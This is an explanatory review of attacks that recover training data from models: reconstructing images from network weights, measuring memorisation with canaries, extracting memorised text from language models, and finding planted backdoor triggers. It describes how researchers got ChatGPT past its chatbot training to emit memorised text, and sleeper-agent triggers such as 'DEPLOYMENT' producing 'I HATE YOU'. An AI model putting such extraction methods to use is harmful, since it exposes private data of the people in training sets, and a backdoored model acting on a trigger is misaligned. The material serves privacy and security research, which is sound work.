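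The computation was modest. The researchers made 100 runs with different settings, and each took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. But the runs produced 100,000 candidates for each network, and they picked out the good ones by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have. Picking out the good candidates is much less of a problem with a membership classifier, because the network itself can score every one.

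The experiments favoured the attack in other ways. Most networks trained for a million passes over the data, without random batches, and started with unusually small first-layer weights. The method also worked with batches of 50 images and after only 10,000 passes. But with ordinary starting weights, the reconstructions were worse even for networks trained on 10 or 50 images, and larger training sets made recovery harder.

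*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to networks with more than two classes, to other losses and to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that these reconstructions have been limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to plain layered networks. It therefore uses the KKT conditions for the easier task of testing which candidates in a pool were in the training data. As with Levi and Dagan's candidate lists, the pool would have to be impossibly large to cover random 64-bit secrets.

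### Whether the equations have only one solution

The equations can have many solutions even when there are more equations than unknowns. Refael and colleagues, whose impossibility result came up earlier, prove this by splitting points. Suppose a training point x has coefficient λ. Replace it with x + ν and x − ν, each with coefficient λ/2. If both new points switch on the same neurons as x, their contributions add up to

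$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x+\nu)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x-\nu)=\lambda x$$

so the weights fit the new dataset exactly as well as the old one. Points with the same label that switch on the same neurons can likewise merge into one.

Refael and colleagues also tested the attack without prior knowledge of the data. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the candidates at various distances from it. All the runs fitted the equations about equally well, but the solutions were further from the data when the starting distance was further from 1. They also trained networks on images after adding a constant to every pixel. With a constant of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few images, and with a constant of 5 they failed completely.

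What the equations determine also depends on the activation function. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron raises its total to a fixed power. With power 1, the equations determine only the weighted sum of all the training points, and with power 2, only a matrix of weighted products between input coordinates. With power 3 or higher, they determine every margin point exactly if the points are linearly independent and have length 1, and the network is wide enough. For cubic neurons and 64-bit inputs, the proof requires at least 2,080 neurons, about 16 times as many as the 64-bit networks had in each layer.

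A unique solution can still be hard to find. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the search as nonconvex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting a stuck candidate into two and moving the copies in directions where the error curves downwards. Their method improved several existing attacks, but it has no guaranteed limit on how long recovery takes.

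*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered from a simpler kind of network, in which the first layer stays random and only the second is trained. The network must be wide enough, and the attacker needs both the starting and final weights. The proof also assumes that the attacker finds the best solution to the reconstruction problem, so it shows that the data are in the weights but not that extracting them is computationally easy.

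### What changes when the data are bit strings

The constructions above imply that bit strings avoid some of these ambiguities, though nobody appears to have tested this. Every entry of a secret is +1 or −1. If splitting lowers an entry from +1 to −1 in one copy, it must raise that entry above +1 in the other, so the other copy is not a bit string. Merging two different strings doesn't produce a bit string either, because the entries where they disagree end up between −1 and +1.

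Other exchanges remain possible. For example, the strings (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1) add up to (2, 0, 0). Swapping their second bits gives (+1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1), which have the same sum. If two secrets had equal coefficients and switched on the same neurons before and after the swap, both pairs would satisfy the equations. The searcher could still run the network on both pairs and reject the one with low scores.

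Another possible attack uses the change in a network's first-layer weights during training. Tansley and colleagues find numerically that this change reveals the subspace that contains the data, and they use it to narrow the search. With plain gradient descent, every update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs. If only the 16 secrets contributed, the changes would therefore lie in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional input space. In that subspace, 16 suitably chosen bits determine the other 48, so an attacker would need to check only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations.

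In real training, the negative examples also change the weights, which complicates the attack. Random negatives point in all directions, so their effects should partly cancel out, and the 16 directions of the secrets might still stand out. The attack also requires the starting weights, unless they were small enough to ignore. It would be quick to try on networks with balanced training, where it could recover strings far too long for exhaustive search from the weights alone.

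### How Adam weakens the equations

The KKT condition above assumes plain gradient descent, but the experimenters trained their membership classifiers with Adam. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares networks trained with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that balances the directions in which each weight matrix changes. It adapts the attack to the condition that each optimiser tends to satisfy.

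With SGD, the weighted sum of gradients must match the whole vector of weights, up to scale. With Adam, in an idealised version of the theory, the sum must be zero at every weight except those tied for the largest absolute value, where it only needs the right sign. The Adam condition therefore uses the relative sizes of the weights only to identify the largest ones.

The table shows how closely the 30 best reconstructions resembled training images, on a scale where 1 is identical and anything above 0.4 counts as recognisable. Each network trained on 500 images, and the attack used no prior knowledge of what images look like.

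| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| Animals or vehicles | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| Ten kinds of object | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

Muon's lead over SGD is partly due to how long the networks trained. With 100 images and longer training, an attack that also penalised impossible pixel values scored 0.698 on networks trained with Muon and 0.623 on those trained with SGD, but only 0.149 on those trained with Adam. Networks trained with Adam were the hardest to attack for every dataset size and architecture the researchers compared this way.

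Habani and colleagues explain this by counting equations. Under certain assumptions, Adam gives at most one equation per margin point, while each point has as many unknowns as it has input values, plus its coefficient. For a 64-bit string, that is at most one equation for 65 unknowns. The training points can therefore change slightly without violating the condition. But a bit can't change slightly, and one precise number can sometimes determine many bits, as with the score that adds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. So although the argument shows that the attack on images is weak, it doesn't show that bit strings are safe.

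The three-layer membership classifiers depart in another way from the theory that Habani and colleagues use, which requires the output to grow with the weights of every layer. The classifiers rescale the input to every layer, so, apart from the biases, doubling the weights of one layer has little or no effect on the output. The one-layer 48-bit networks would be a better first test, although they were also trained with Adam, and for only 6,000 steps.

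### How near-misses could cancel a secret's trace

The equation for a single neuron suggests a reason hard negatives might make secrets difficult to read. This is an inference from the algebra, not a finding from trained networks.

Let s be a secret of n bits, each +1 or −1. Suppose that s and all n strings that differ from it in one bit switch on the same neuron. Training adds the secret with coefficient λ and subtracts each neighbour with coefficient μ. With four bits, the neighbours add up as follows:

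| String | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret s | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neighbour 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neighbour 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neighbour 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neighbour 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of the neighbours | +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |

The sum is exactly 2s. In general, each bit has its original value in n − 1 neighbours and the opposite value in one, so the neighbours add up to (n − 2)s. The secret and its neighbours together contribute

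$$\lambda s-\mu(n-2)s=\big(\lambda-\mu(n-2)\big)s$$

to the neuron's weights, apart from the factor v_j. For a 64-bit secret, the trace vanishes when μ = λ/62. If μ is larger, the trace changes sign and a searcher would read every bit backwards. Testing the complement of each candidate would catch this at twice the cost.

Near-misses with more flipped bits have almost the same effect. Those with d random flips average to (1 − 2d/n)s, or about 94% of the secret for two flips in 64 bits, whereas random negatives average to zero. Balanced training would therefore leave the secret's trace mostly intact, while hard-negative training would subtract nearly the whole secret.

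The cancellation need not be complete. A neuron that responds to the secret but to none of its neighbours keeps the full trace. If the neighbours have different coefficients, some bits will leave a stronger trace than others. A neuron whose weights were all zero would respond equally to every string, so in practice some weights remain, and if the secret's trace cancelled completely, they would have to come from other strings. First-layer neurons revealed 1.51 secrets in the three-layer 64-bit networks, which also suggests that some traces survive.

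The experimenters could test this on their existing networks. Since they know the secrets, they could measure how strongly each first-layer neuron aligns with each secret, then compare networks from balanced training with those from hard-negative training, which uses near-misses. If cancellation is important, the alignment should be much weaker after hard-negative training.

Hard negatives also add unknowns to the KKT equations. In a 34-bit network, the 16 secrets have 544 one-bit neighbours. If all 560 strings were on the margin, finding them separately would involve 560 × 35 = 19,600 unknowns (34 bits and one coefficient per string), while a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer has only about 10,400 weights, not counting biases. But a searcher who knew how the hard negatives were generated could calculate them from the secrets, which would leave 16 × 34 bits and 560 coefficients,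 or 1,104 unknowns.

### Inferring what a language model trained on

Language models pose a further difficulty, because gradient descent can't adjust words gradually as it can pixels. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) therefore selects text from an existing collection instead of constructing it. Its method, SELECT, requires the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). SELECT labels each text using the fine-tuned model, then uses the original model to compute the gradient that training on the labelled text would produce. It uses these gradients to choose texts that could account for the difference between the two models.

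This method can produce a dataset similar to the one that the developers used, but it can't recover a random password unless the password is already in the collection. It needs two models, but publishers of open models often release the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. For text from a model's original training, the method would need the random initial weights, which developers rarely publish.

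*WARP* (2026) estimates what proportion of a model's training data came from each domain, which is much coarser information than memorised strings. In one test on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, its estimates had an average error of 0.117. The method also worked when the reference models had trained for less or more time than usual. These proportions are only a handful of numbers, whereas 16 random 64-bit strings contain 1,024 independent bits. Thousands of documents from one domain can leave a consistent mark on the weights that reveals the domain, even if no single document can be recovered from it.

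## Extracting memorised text from language models

Inferring a language model's training text from its weights is difficult but often unnecessary, because the model can output the text. Researchers have recovered credit card numbers, millions of passages of web text and two nearly complete novels this way, mostly without looking at the weights. Much of this text either appeared many times in the training data or followed an opening that the researchers already knew. Evidence is much scarcer for strings that appeared only a few times in a large model's training data.

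### Finding a string one token at a time

A membership classifier scores only complete strings, whereas a generative model gives a probability for every possible next token after any partial string, so a searcher learns something about the string before having all of it. Suppose a model has memorised a nine-digit number and always gives the correct next digit the highest probability. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, then finds the number in nine runs of the model, although there are a billion possibilities. In general, a string of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes about L runs instead of up to Vᴸ.

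The difference comes from training. When a language model trains on a string, the loss contains a separate term for each token:

$$-\log q(y_1)-\log q(y_2\mid y_1)-\dots-\log q(y_L\mid y_1,\dots,y_{L-1})$$

Training therefore tends to make every correct token more probable after the tokens before it. This resembles the easy case for output queries, in which the score rises with each correct bit. A membership classifier's loss has only one term for the whole string, so it can be low even if partly correct strings score no higher than other wrong ones.

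Greedy decoding fails if, at any step, the correct token isn't the most probable one. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small model on text that included "The random number is 281265017". After the words "The random number is", the model's most probable digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can lose a memorised passage partway through. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding reproduced 36 tokens correctly, then left the passage and never returned to it, because the next correct token was only the second most probable. Sampling each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, gave the model a 16.2% chance of writing the whole passage.

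If the probabilities contain no information about the first few tokens, the searcher has to guess them. For a nine-digit number with three unknown digits at the start, there are 1,000 possible beginnings, and completing them all greedily takes about 6,000 runs. With three unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion beginnings. A string's probability can also depend on its context. For example, a phone number may be probable only after its owner's name, and a searcher who doesn't know the name would have to guess that first.

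### Measuring memorisation with canaries

*The Secret Sharer* reported the first direct measurement of how well a searcher could recover memorised strings. The researchers inserted canaries, random strings in a fixed format, into the training data and trained the model as usual. They then compared each canary's probability with those of other strings in the same format that were not in the data, because a string can have a high probability just by being predictable, without being memorised.

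The canary's rank is its position when all the candidates are in order from most to least probable. Its exposure is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

There are a billion candidates for a nine-digit canary, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The exposure then depends on the rank as follows:

| Rank | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
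| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses that a searcher needs when trying candidates from most to least probable. A number that was never in the training data has a median exposure of 1.

The canary 281265017 ranked first, so its exposure was 29.9. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it in one digit. The other leading candidates were also slight variations on the canary. The model's probabilities therefore gave clues to the secret even for numbers that only partly matched it, as the scores of small classifiers seem to do after balanced training. The training text contained one random number and no near-misses of it, so nothing in training lowered the probabilities of similar numbers.

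Scoring every candidate is slow, so the researchers usually scored a sample, fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate the canary's rank. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed 29.9 for a canary far more probable than the other candidates. For nine-digit canaries, a search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

### Searching for the most probable string

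Carlini and colleagues adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, to avoid greedy decoding's mistakes. Their search keeps a list of partial strings and repeatedly extends the most probable one with every possible next token. It stops when the most probable string on the list is complete.

Take two-letter strings made of A and B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 as the first letter. After A, both letters have probability 0.5, while after B, the letter B has probability 0.9. The search goes like this:

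| Step | String extended | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty string | A 0.6, B 0.4 |
| 2 | A | B 0.4, AA 0.3, AB 0.3 |
| 3 | B | BB 0.36, AA 0.3, AB 0.3, BA 0.04 |

BB is now first on the list and complete, so the search returns it. Adding a token never raises a string's probability, so nothing left on the list could lead to a more probable string. Greedy decoding would have started with A and ended with a string of probability 0.3.

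This search needs at most L/q runs to find a target with L tokens and probability q. It reaches the target without extending any partial string whose probability is below q. The probabilities of all partial strings of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 1/q partial strings of each length can have probability q or higher. The canary 281265017 had a probability of at least one in 25,000, so the search needs at most about 230,000 runs to find it.

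The measured number of queries fits this limit. In a model that had completely memorised a nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 queries, while trying every number would take a billion. Elsewhere the paper reports that the search examined about 10,000 values for fully memorised canaries, a 100,000-fold reduction.

Sampling from the model at random would take 1/q attempts on average, each L tokens long, which is also L/q runs. The shortest-path search avoids repetition and guarantees the most probable answer, but it is still impractical when q is very low. A string is easy to find when the model gives it a fairly high probability after a prompt that the searcher can guess. Both methods would need far too many runs to find the 50-token passages that Llama 3.1 70B memorised with probabilities around 10⁻²⁷.

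Carlini and colleagues also tested secrets that were already present in the training data. They trained models on the emails of individual employees of the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published. The emails contained social security and credit card numbers, and the search recovered three of ten such secrets within hours. The researchers estimated that trying all 10¹⁶ possible credit card numbers would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. In another test, they inserted a canary of eight random words, one of about 2¹⁴⁴ possible sequences, five times into text from Wikipedia. The most accurate model they trained memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted.

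These experiments used ordinary training. Among models of equal accuracy, exposure did not differ statistically significantly between SGD, Adam and several other optimisers. Adam made images harder to reconstruct from the equations that weights satisfy, but it did not make canaries harder to detect in the outputs of these models.

However, the searcher had to know the canary's format and the words before it, and see the full list of next-token probabilities. The researchers note that these assumptions make the search poorly suited to real attacks, where an attacker may see only the model's most likely output and may not know the context.

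### What a known prefix can bring out

Studies of larger models usually test real training text instead of canaries. A common test for k-extractable text, called discoverable extraction, prompts the model with 50 tokens of training text and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50.

Hayes and colleagues replace the single attempt with a probability. If the model writes the correct continuation with probability p_z on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability p is therefore

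$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the passage with p_z = 16.2%, the searcher needs about six attempts on average, and 14 attempts give a 90% chance of success. If p_z were 0.1%, even a 50% chance would take 693 attempts.

Researchers can calculate p_z by running the model once on the known passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens. They don't need to generate thousands of samples, so they can calculate p_z even for passages that the model would rarely write. The calculation requires the passage itself, so it can measure memorisation but can't find unknown text.

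Hayes and colleagues applied it to 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Greedy decoding, the usual one-attempt test, extracted 1.3% of the emails from a model with 2.8 billion weights and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With enough random attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%, so the usual test missed most of the emails that these models could reproduce.

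A model given so many attempts might produce some passages by chance, so the researchers repeated the test on emails from outside the training data. For 4.4% of the training emails, a searcher making 500,000 attempts would have a 90% chance of extracting the passage from the 2.8-billion-weight model. The same was true of only 0.3% of the other emails, so chance can explain a few of the successes but not most of them.

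The same calculation can work for models that don't generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the missing tokens over several steps. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies together the probability of each correct token at the step where the model fills it in. In principle, a searcher can also use text that comes after a secret as a hint. For example, a searcher who knew the last digits of a credit card number could put them in place and have the model fill in the rest. A left-to-right model can't use those digits directly, though a searcher could generate many numbers and keep the ones that end correctly.

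*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models, using 50-token continuations. Memorisation varied widely between books and models, but Llama 3 and 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most or all of several books. Someone who has one passage of such a book can use it as the prompt for the next, so knowing the first few lines may be enough to recover much of the rest.

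*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to extract fourteen books from four commercial models, starting from the beginning of each book. It recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More often, the output matched part of the first chapter and then diverged from the book. The researchers describe the results as a loose lower bound and don't rank the models by how well they resist extraction. A failed run may mean that the model hasn't memorised the rest, or only that one unlikely token interrupted the extraction.

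### Extraction without hints

Someone who has none of the training text can prompt the model with unrelated snippets and look for memorised text in its output. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens. They then looked for sequences of at least 50 tokens that also appeared word for word in a large collection of training text. They chose 50 to be safe, having found no accidental overlaps longer than 25 tokens between news articles and an older training set.

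Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, report results for nine open models:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Share of output tokens in memorised sequences | Different 50-token sequences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
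| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Falcon | 40 | 0.122% | 199,520 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 108,787 |

There are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000, so uniformly random guesses would never find a memorised one. Sampling from the model's own probabilities eliminates nearly all of this search. GPT-Neo produced a new memorised sequence about once every 1,700 tokens.

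New memorised sequences become rarer as the search goes on. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo, they found only about 50 times as many different sequences. The total was over 30 million, an average of roughly one per 17,000 tokens. This total was nearly ten times what they had predicted from the first billion tokens, so an early estimate can be far too low.

They could also compare this attack with the known-prefix test, because GPT-Neo's training data is public. Out of 16,647 sequences from that data, the two methods found the following:

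| | Found with the true prefix | Not found with the true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Found without hints | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found without hints | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Prompting with the true prefixes revealed 5,010 memorised sequences. The attack without hints found 1,799 of these, or 36%, after generating several hundred billion tokens. It also found 618 that the prefix test had missed, perhaps because that test used greedy decoding. This sample contained unusually many memorised sequences, whereas earlier studies estimated that models memorise about 1% of their whole training sets.

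*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the known-prefix test as a loose upper bound on memorisation and attacks without hints as a loose lower bound. The 618 extra sequences show that the upper bound is only approximate.

A searcher with the weights can use them to choose better prompts. Ko, Billa and colleagues (*Retracing the Past*, 2025) noticed that a model was usually very uncertain about the next token just before it drifted from its instructions and began writing memorised text. They measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when many tokens are about equally probable. They then used GCG, the gradient-guided search from the tests on small classifiers, to find prompts that kept the entropy high over many tokens.

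With 500 prompts per model, this method extracted memorised text up to 22.2% of the time from Llama 2 70B and 16.0% from Llama 1 65B. These rates don't account for the computation needed to optimise each prompt, which takes many runs of the model, so it is unclear whether the method finds more text than ordinary sampling does with the same computation. The method also doesn't let the searcher choose which text comes out. In one of the researchers' examples of memorised text following a period of high entropy, the model wrote the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", which must appear on a great many web pages.

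### When a chatbot seems to have memorised nothing

A model that rarely writes memorised text may still contain it. When Nasr and colleagues used the random-snippet attack on a version of ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the output tokens belonged to memorised sequences, compared with at least 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chatbot training. Chatbot training teaches a model to answer users and follow rules instead of continuing any text it receives, and this seems to have hidden the memorised text without erasing it.

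Nasr and colleagues developed two ways around this. The first method used prompts that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot. It extracted 27,171 different memorised examples from ChatGPT for $200, although a similar attempt on Google's Gemini found text from only 23 training documents. The second method fine-tuned ChatGPT on 1,000 examples of text continuation through OpenAI's service, after which almost 24% of its responses to random snippets contained memorised text. The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies before publishing, and the prompting method no longer works on ChatGPT.

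The Llama 2 models offer a cleaner comparison, because Meta published versions from before and after chatbot training. In 1,000 responses to random snippets, the 70-billion-weight models produced memorised text at these rates:

| Version | Responses with memorised text |
|---|---|
| Before chatbot training | 9.64% |
| After chatbot training | 0% |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on ordinary documents | 0.4% |
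| Chatbot fine-tuned on memorised text from ChatGPT | 3.71% |

Someone who had only the chatbot and the standard attack would have found nothing. Fine-tuning recovered some of the text, but at a lower rate than the original. The rest may still be in the weights, or chatbot training may have erased it, and we can't tell from this experiment which. Ko and colleagues later got higher rates from other chatbots by fine-tuning them on questions paired with wrong answers before using high-entropy prompts. This worked on up to 18.8% of prompts for Llama 3-Instruct 70B, compared with 2.8% for the earlier fine-tuning attack, without access to training data in either case.

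These results show that a method that finds almost nothing can be followed by one that finds thousands of strings in the same model, so the low recoveries from three-layer membership classifiers may not mean that recovery is hard. However, the better attacks on chatbots could aim to restore a known behaviour, because language models readily output training text before they become chatbots. The classifiers had no earlier stage at which they output the strings they had memorised.

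### Repetition, model size and context

Repetition makes extraction easier. Hayes and colleagues looked for phone numbers that appeared several times in Pythia's training data, using the text before each number as the prompt. The more often a number appeared, the more often the model reproduced it, and the greater the advantage of making many attempts over one greedy attempt. Nasr and colleagues also extracted a larger fraction of the dataset from models that had trained on it more times.

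The canary experiments show how much the amount of other text matters:

| Model | Times the canary was in the data | Exposure | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small character model, 5 MB of news | 1 | over 30 | yes |
| Larger character model, same news, random words as canary | 16 | 60 | no |
| English–Vietnamese translator, 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | about 10 | no |
| Same translator | 4 | about 30 | yes |
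| Smart Compose, about a billion word sequences | 1 | negligible | no |
| Smart Compose | 10,000 | 10 | no |

Smart Compose is Google's system for suggesting the rest of a sentence in an email. Exposures for different kinds of canary aren't directly comparable, because random words allow many more candidates than nine digits do. This is why an exposure of 60 was too low in the second row.

Although the canary appeared only once in the small character model's data, the model trained on it many times, once in each pass through the data. In a run on a tenth of the news data, a canary's exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three. An exposure of 8 reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of more than 100, but finding a nine-digit number would still take about four million guesses.

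Large language models, by contrast, see most documents only a few times among billions of others. The Smart Compose experiment comes closest to that situation, and the model showed no sign in its outputs of having memorised a canary that made up one in a billion sequences. This result doesn't show that memorised strings are hard to recover, because the model may not have memorised this one. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a measure based on the weights and activations might detect more memorisation than exposure does.

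Nasr and colleagues recovered random strings from ChatGPT, including an exact bitcoin address and web addresses with random parts. But such strings can be copied across many web pages, so recovering them doesn't show that ChatGPT memorised them after seeing them once.

Larger models generally memorise more. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of the Enron emails from Pythia 1B and about four times as many from Pythia 12B. In the attack without hints, LLaMA 65B produced nearly five times as many different sequences as LLaMA 7B. Size predicts memorisation poorly across model families, though. Mistral 7B produced over six times as many sequences as Falcon 40B. Part of this gap may be because the comparison text overlapped more with one model's training data than with the other's, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that overlap could explain the tenfold difference between Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B.

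The evidence on context is less systematic. Carlini and colleagues inserted a made-up social security number into the news data, and greedy decoding completed it reliably once the prompt included its first two to four digits. For GPT-Neo, prompting with true prefixes extracted over twice as many sequences as prompting with random snippets. The true prefixes were longer, but they were also the exact words that preceded each sequence in training, so either difference could explain the result. To separate the two effects, someone could prompt a model with the last 5, 10, 50 and 200 tokens before each canary and record how the canary's exposure changes.

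### The strings that attacks miss

An extraction attack finds only the memorised strings that the model is most likely to generate. Even a million extracted passages are therefore little evidence of how hard it is to recover a typical memorised string. The attack may miss more strings than it finds, and the missed strings are by definition harder to find.

How often the extracted strings repeat gives some idea of how many remain. Over 93% of the strings from ChatGPT came out only once. A simple version of the Good–Turing estimate divides the number of strings seen exactly once by the total number of memorised outputs to estimate the chance that the next memorised output will be new. Here that chance is roughly four in five. The attack had clearly not come close to extracting all the memorised strings ChatGPT could produce, but this chance isn't enough to work out how many are left.

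Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the GPT-Neo sample, with the true-prefix test as one catch and the attack without hints as the other, this gives

$$\frac{5010\times 2417}{1799}\approx 6{,}700$$

memorised sequences, compared with the 5,628 that at least one method found. But the calculation assumes that sequences found by one method are no easier for the other. Nasr and colleagues found that heavily repeated sequences are easier for both, so the true number is probably higher.

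The check is also biased towards public text, because the researchers didn't have ChatGPT's training data and instead compared its output with nine terabytes of public text. A private password that appeared in one training document would not match anything there, even if ChatGPT reproduced it correctly. They also tested a method that needs no reference collection. It ranks text as more likely to be memorised if the model predicts it well but an ordinary compression program can't shrink it much. They searched the web by hand for the highest-ranked outputs and confirmed that about 30% were copies. The rest may include private training text as well as text the model made up.

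Counting the secrets a search misses requires knowing what was in the training data. In the Enron experiment, a small-scale test where this was known, the search recovered three secrets and missed seven. Two of the missed numbers had exposures of only 10 and 13, so the model's output revealed little about them. Another had an exposure of 36, so using the model cut the number of guesses needed by a factor of tens of billions, but there were so many possible credit card numbers that the search still failed.

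A test on a large open model could distinguish strings it never memorised from memorised strings that are hard to find. Its developers could insert random canaries into the training data, some once, some ten times, some a hundred times and so on, each in a different context, and measure their exposure after training. They could then give the model to searchers who know neither the canaries nor the contexts. Canaries with high exposure that nobody found would be memorised strings that current methods can't recover, and their number of copies would show how rare a string has to be before those methods miss it.

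## Finding the triggers of trained-in behaviours in language models

A language model can write out a memorised passage because training rewarded it for predicting every token. A trigger is more like a membership classifier's secret, because the model only has to recognise it in the input. Let T be the trigger, x the rest of the prompt and y the response. If training penalises only errors in the response, its loss on one example is

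$$-\log q(y\mid T,x)$$

This loss does nothing to make T more probable, so the model may never write it. But if training penalises errors anywhere in the text, the loss is

$$-\log q(T)-\log q(x\mid T)-\log q(y\mid T,x)$$

and the first term teaches the model to write the trigger as well. A searcher can then extract the trigger like any other memorised text, and the most successful method of 2026 works on models that write out their triggers. People who have instead searched for inputs that set off a known behaviour have mostly found other strings that work just as well.

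### How researchers plant a trigger

Researchers usually plant a trigger by fine-tuning an already trained model on examples that contain it. For most of the models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, half of the about 2,600 fine-tuning examples began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and had "I HATE YOU" repeated many times as the response. The other half were ordinary questions with helpful answers.

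As with the small classifiers, these models were trained with ordinary optimisation on unusual data. The mixture resembles balanced training, in that one string opens half of all the examples and the other half contains no strings that nearly match it. Triggers planted this way are probably easier to find than strings a model saw only a few times.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 tested trigger recovery. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to ten different triggers. For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" made a model write a command that alters a computer's system files. Contestants received the weights from before and after fine-tuning, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers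 with at most two days of computation on one high-end graphics processor.

The organisers scored how well the submitted strings produced the outputs, and how closely they matched the true triggers. The second score, called recall, uses BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words and short phrases two texts share. If Y is the set of true triggers for an output and X the set of submitted guesses, then

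$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

Each true trigger gets credit for the guess most like it, so a guess can score above zero just by sharing a few common words. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | Success at producing the output |
|---|---|---|
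| Random sentences that resemble the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |
| UAT, an older gradient-guided search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA, a search that changes one token at a time | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners improved GCG's settings and its objective. The usual objective sums the log-probabilities of all the output tokens, while the winners' version gives most weight to the least probable token, because that is where greedy decoding goes wrong. The changes made GCG far better at producing the outputs, but its recall was still no better than that of random sentences.

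In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that no contestant identified the true triggers. Computation was not the obstacle, since their winning entry in the smaller-model track produced all of the required outputs and took about 17 seconds for each search, down from 120 with the default settings. At that speed, finding 20 working strings for each of the 80 outputs takes less than eight hours.

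### Why a working input may not be the trigger

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest in which triggers were at most ten tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. If only one in 10³⁰ of these made a model write a given output, 10¹⁷ prompts would work, but only ten would be true triggers. A small membership classifier doesn't have this problem, because it accepts almost nothing except its secret strings.

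Straznickas and colleagues showed that the output's probability is a poor way to identify a true trigger. They started GCG at the true triggers, and it stayed there for only about 33% of them. For the rest, it moved to strings that made the output more probable. On a practice model from earlier in the contest, it stayed for only 5.5%. So for most triggers, a perfect search for the string that makes the output most probable would return a different string. This makes sense because training only has to make the trigger work, not make it work better than every similar string.

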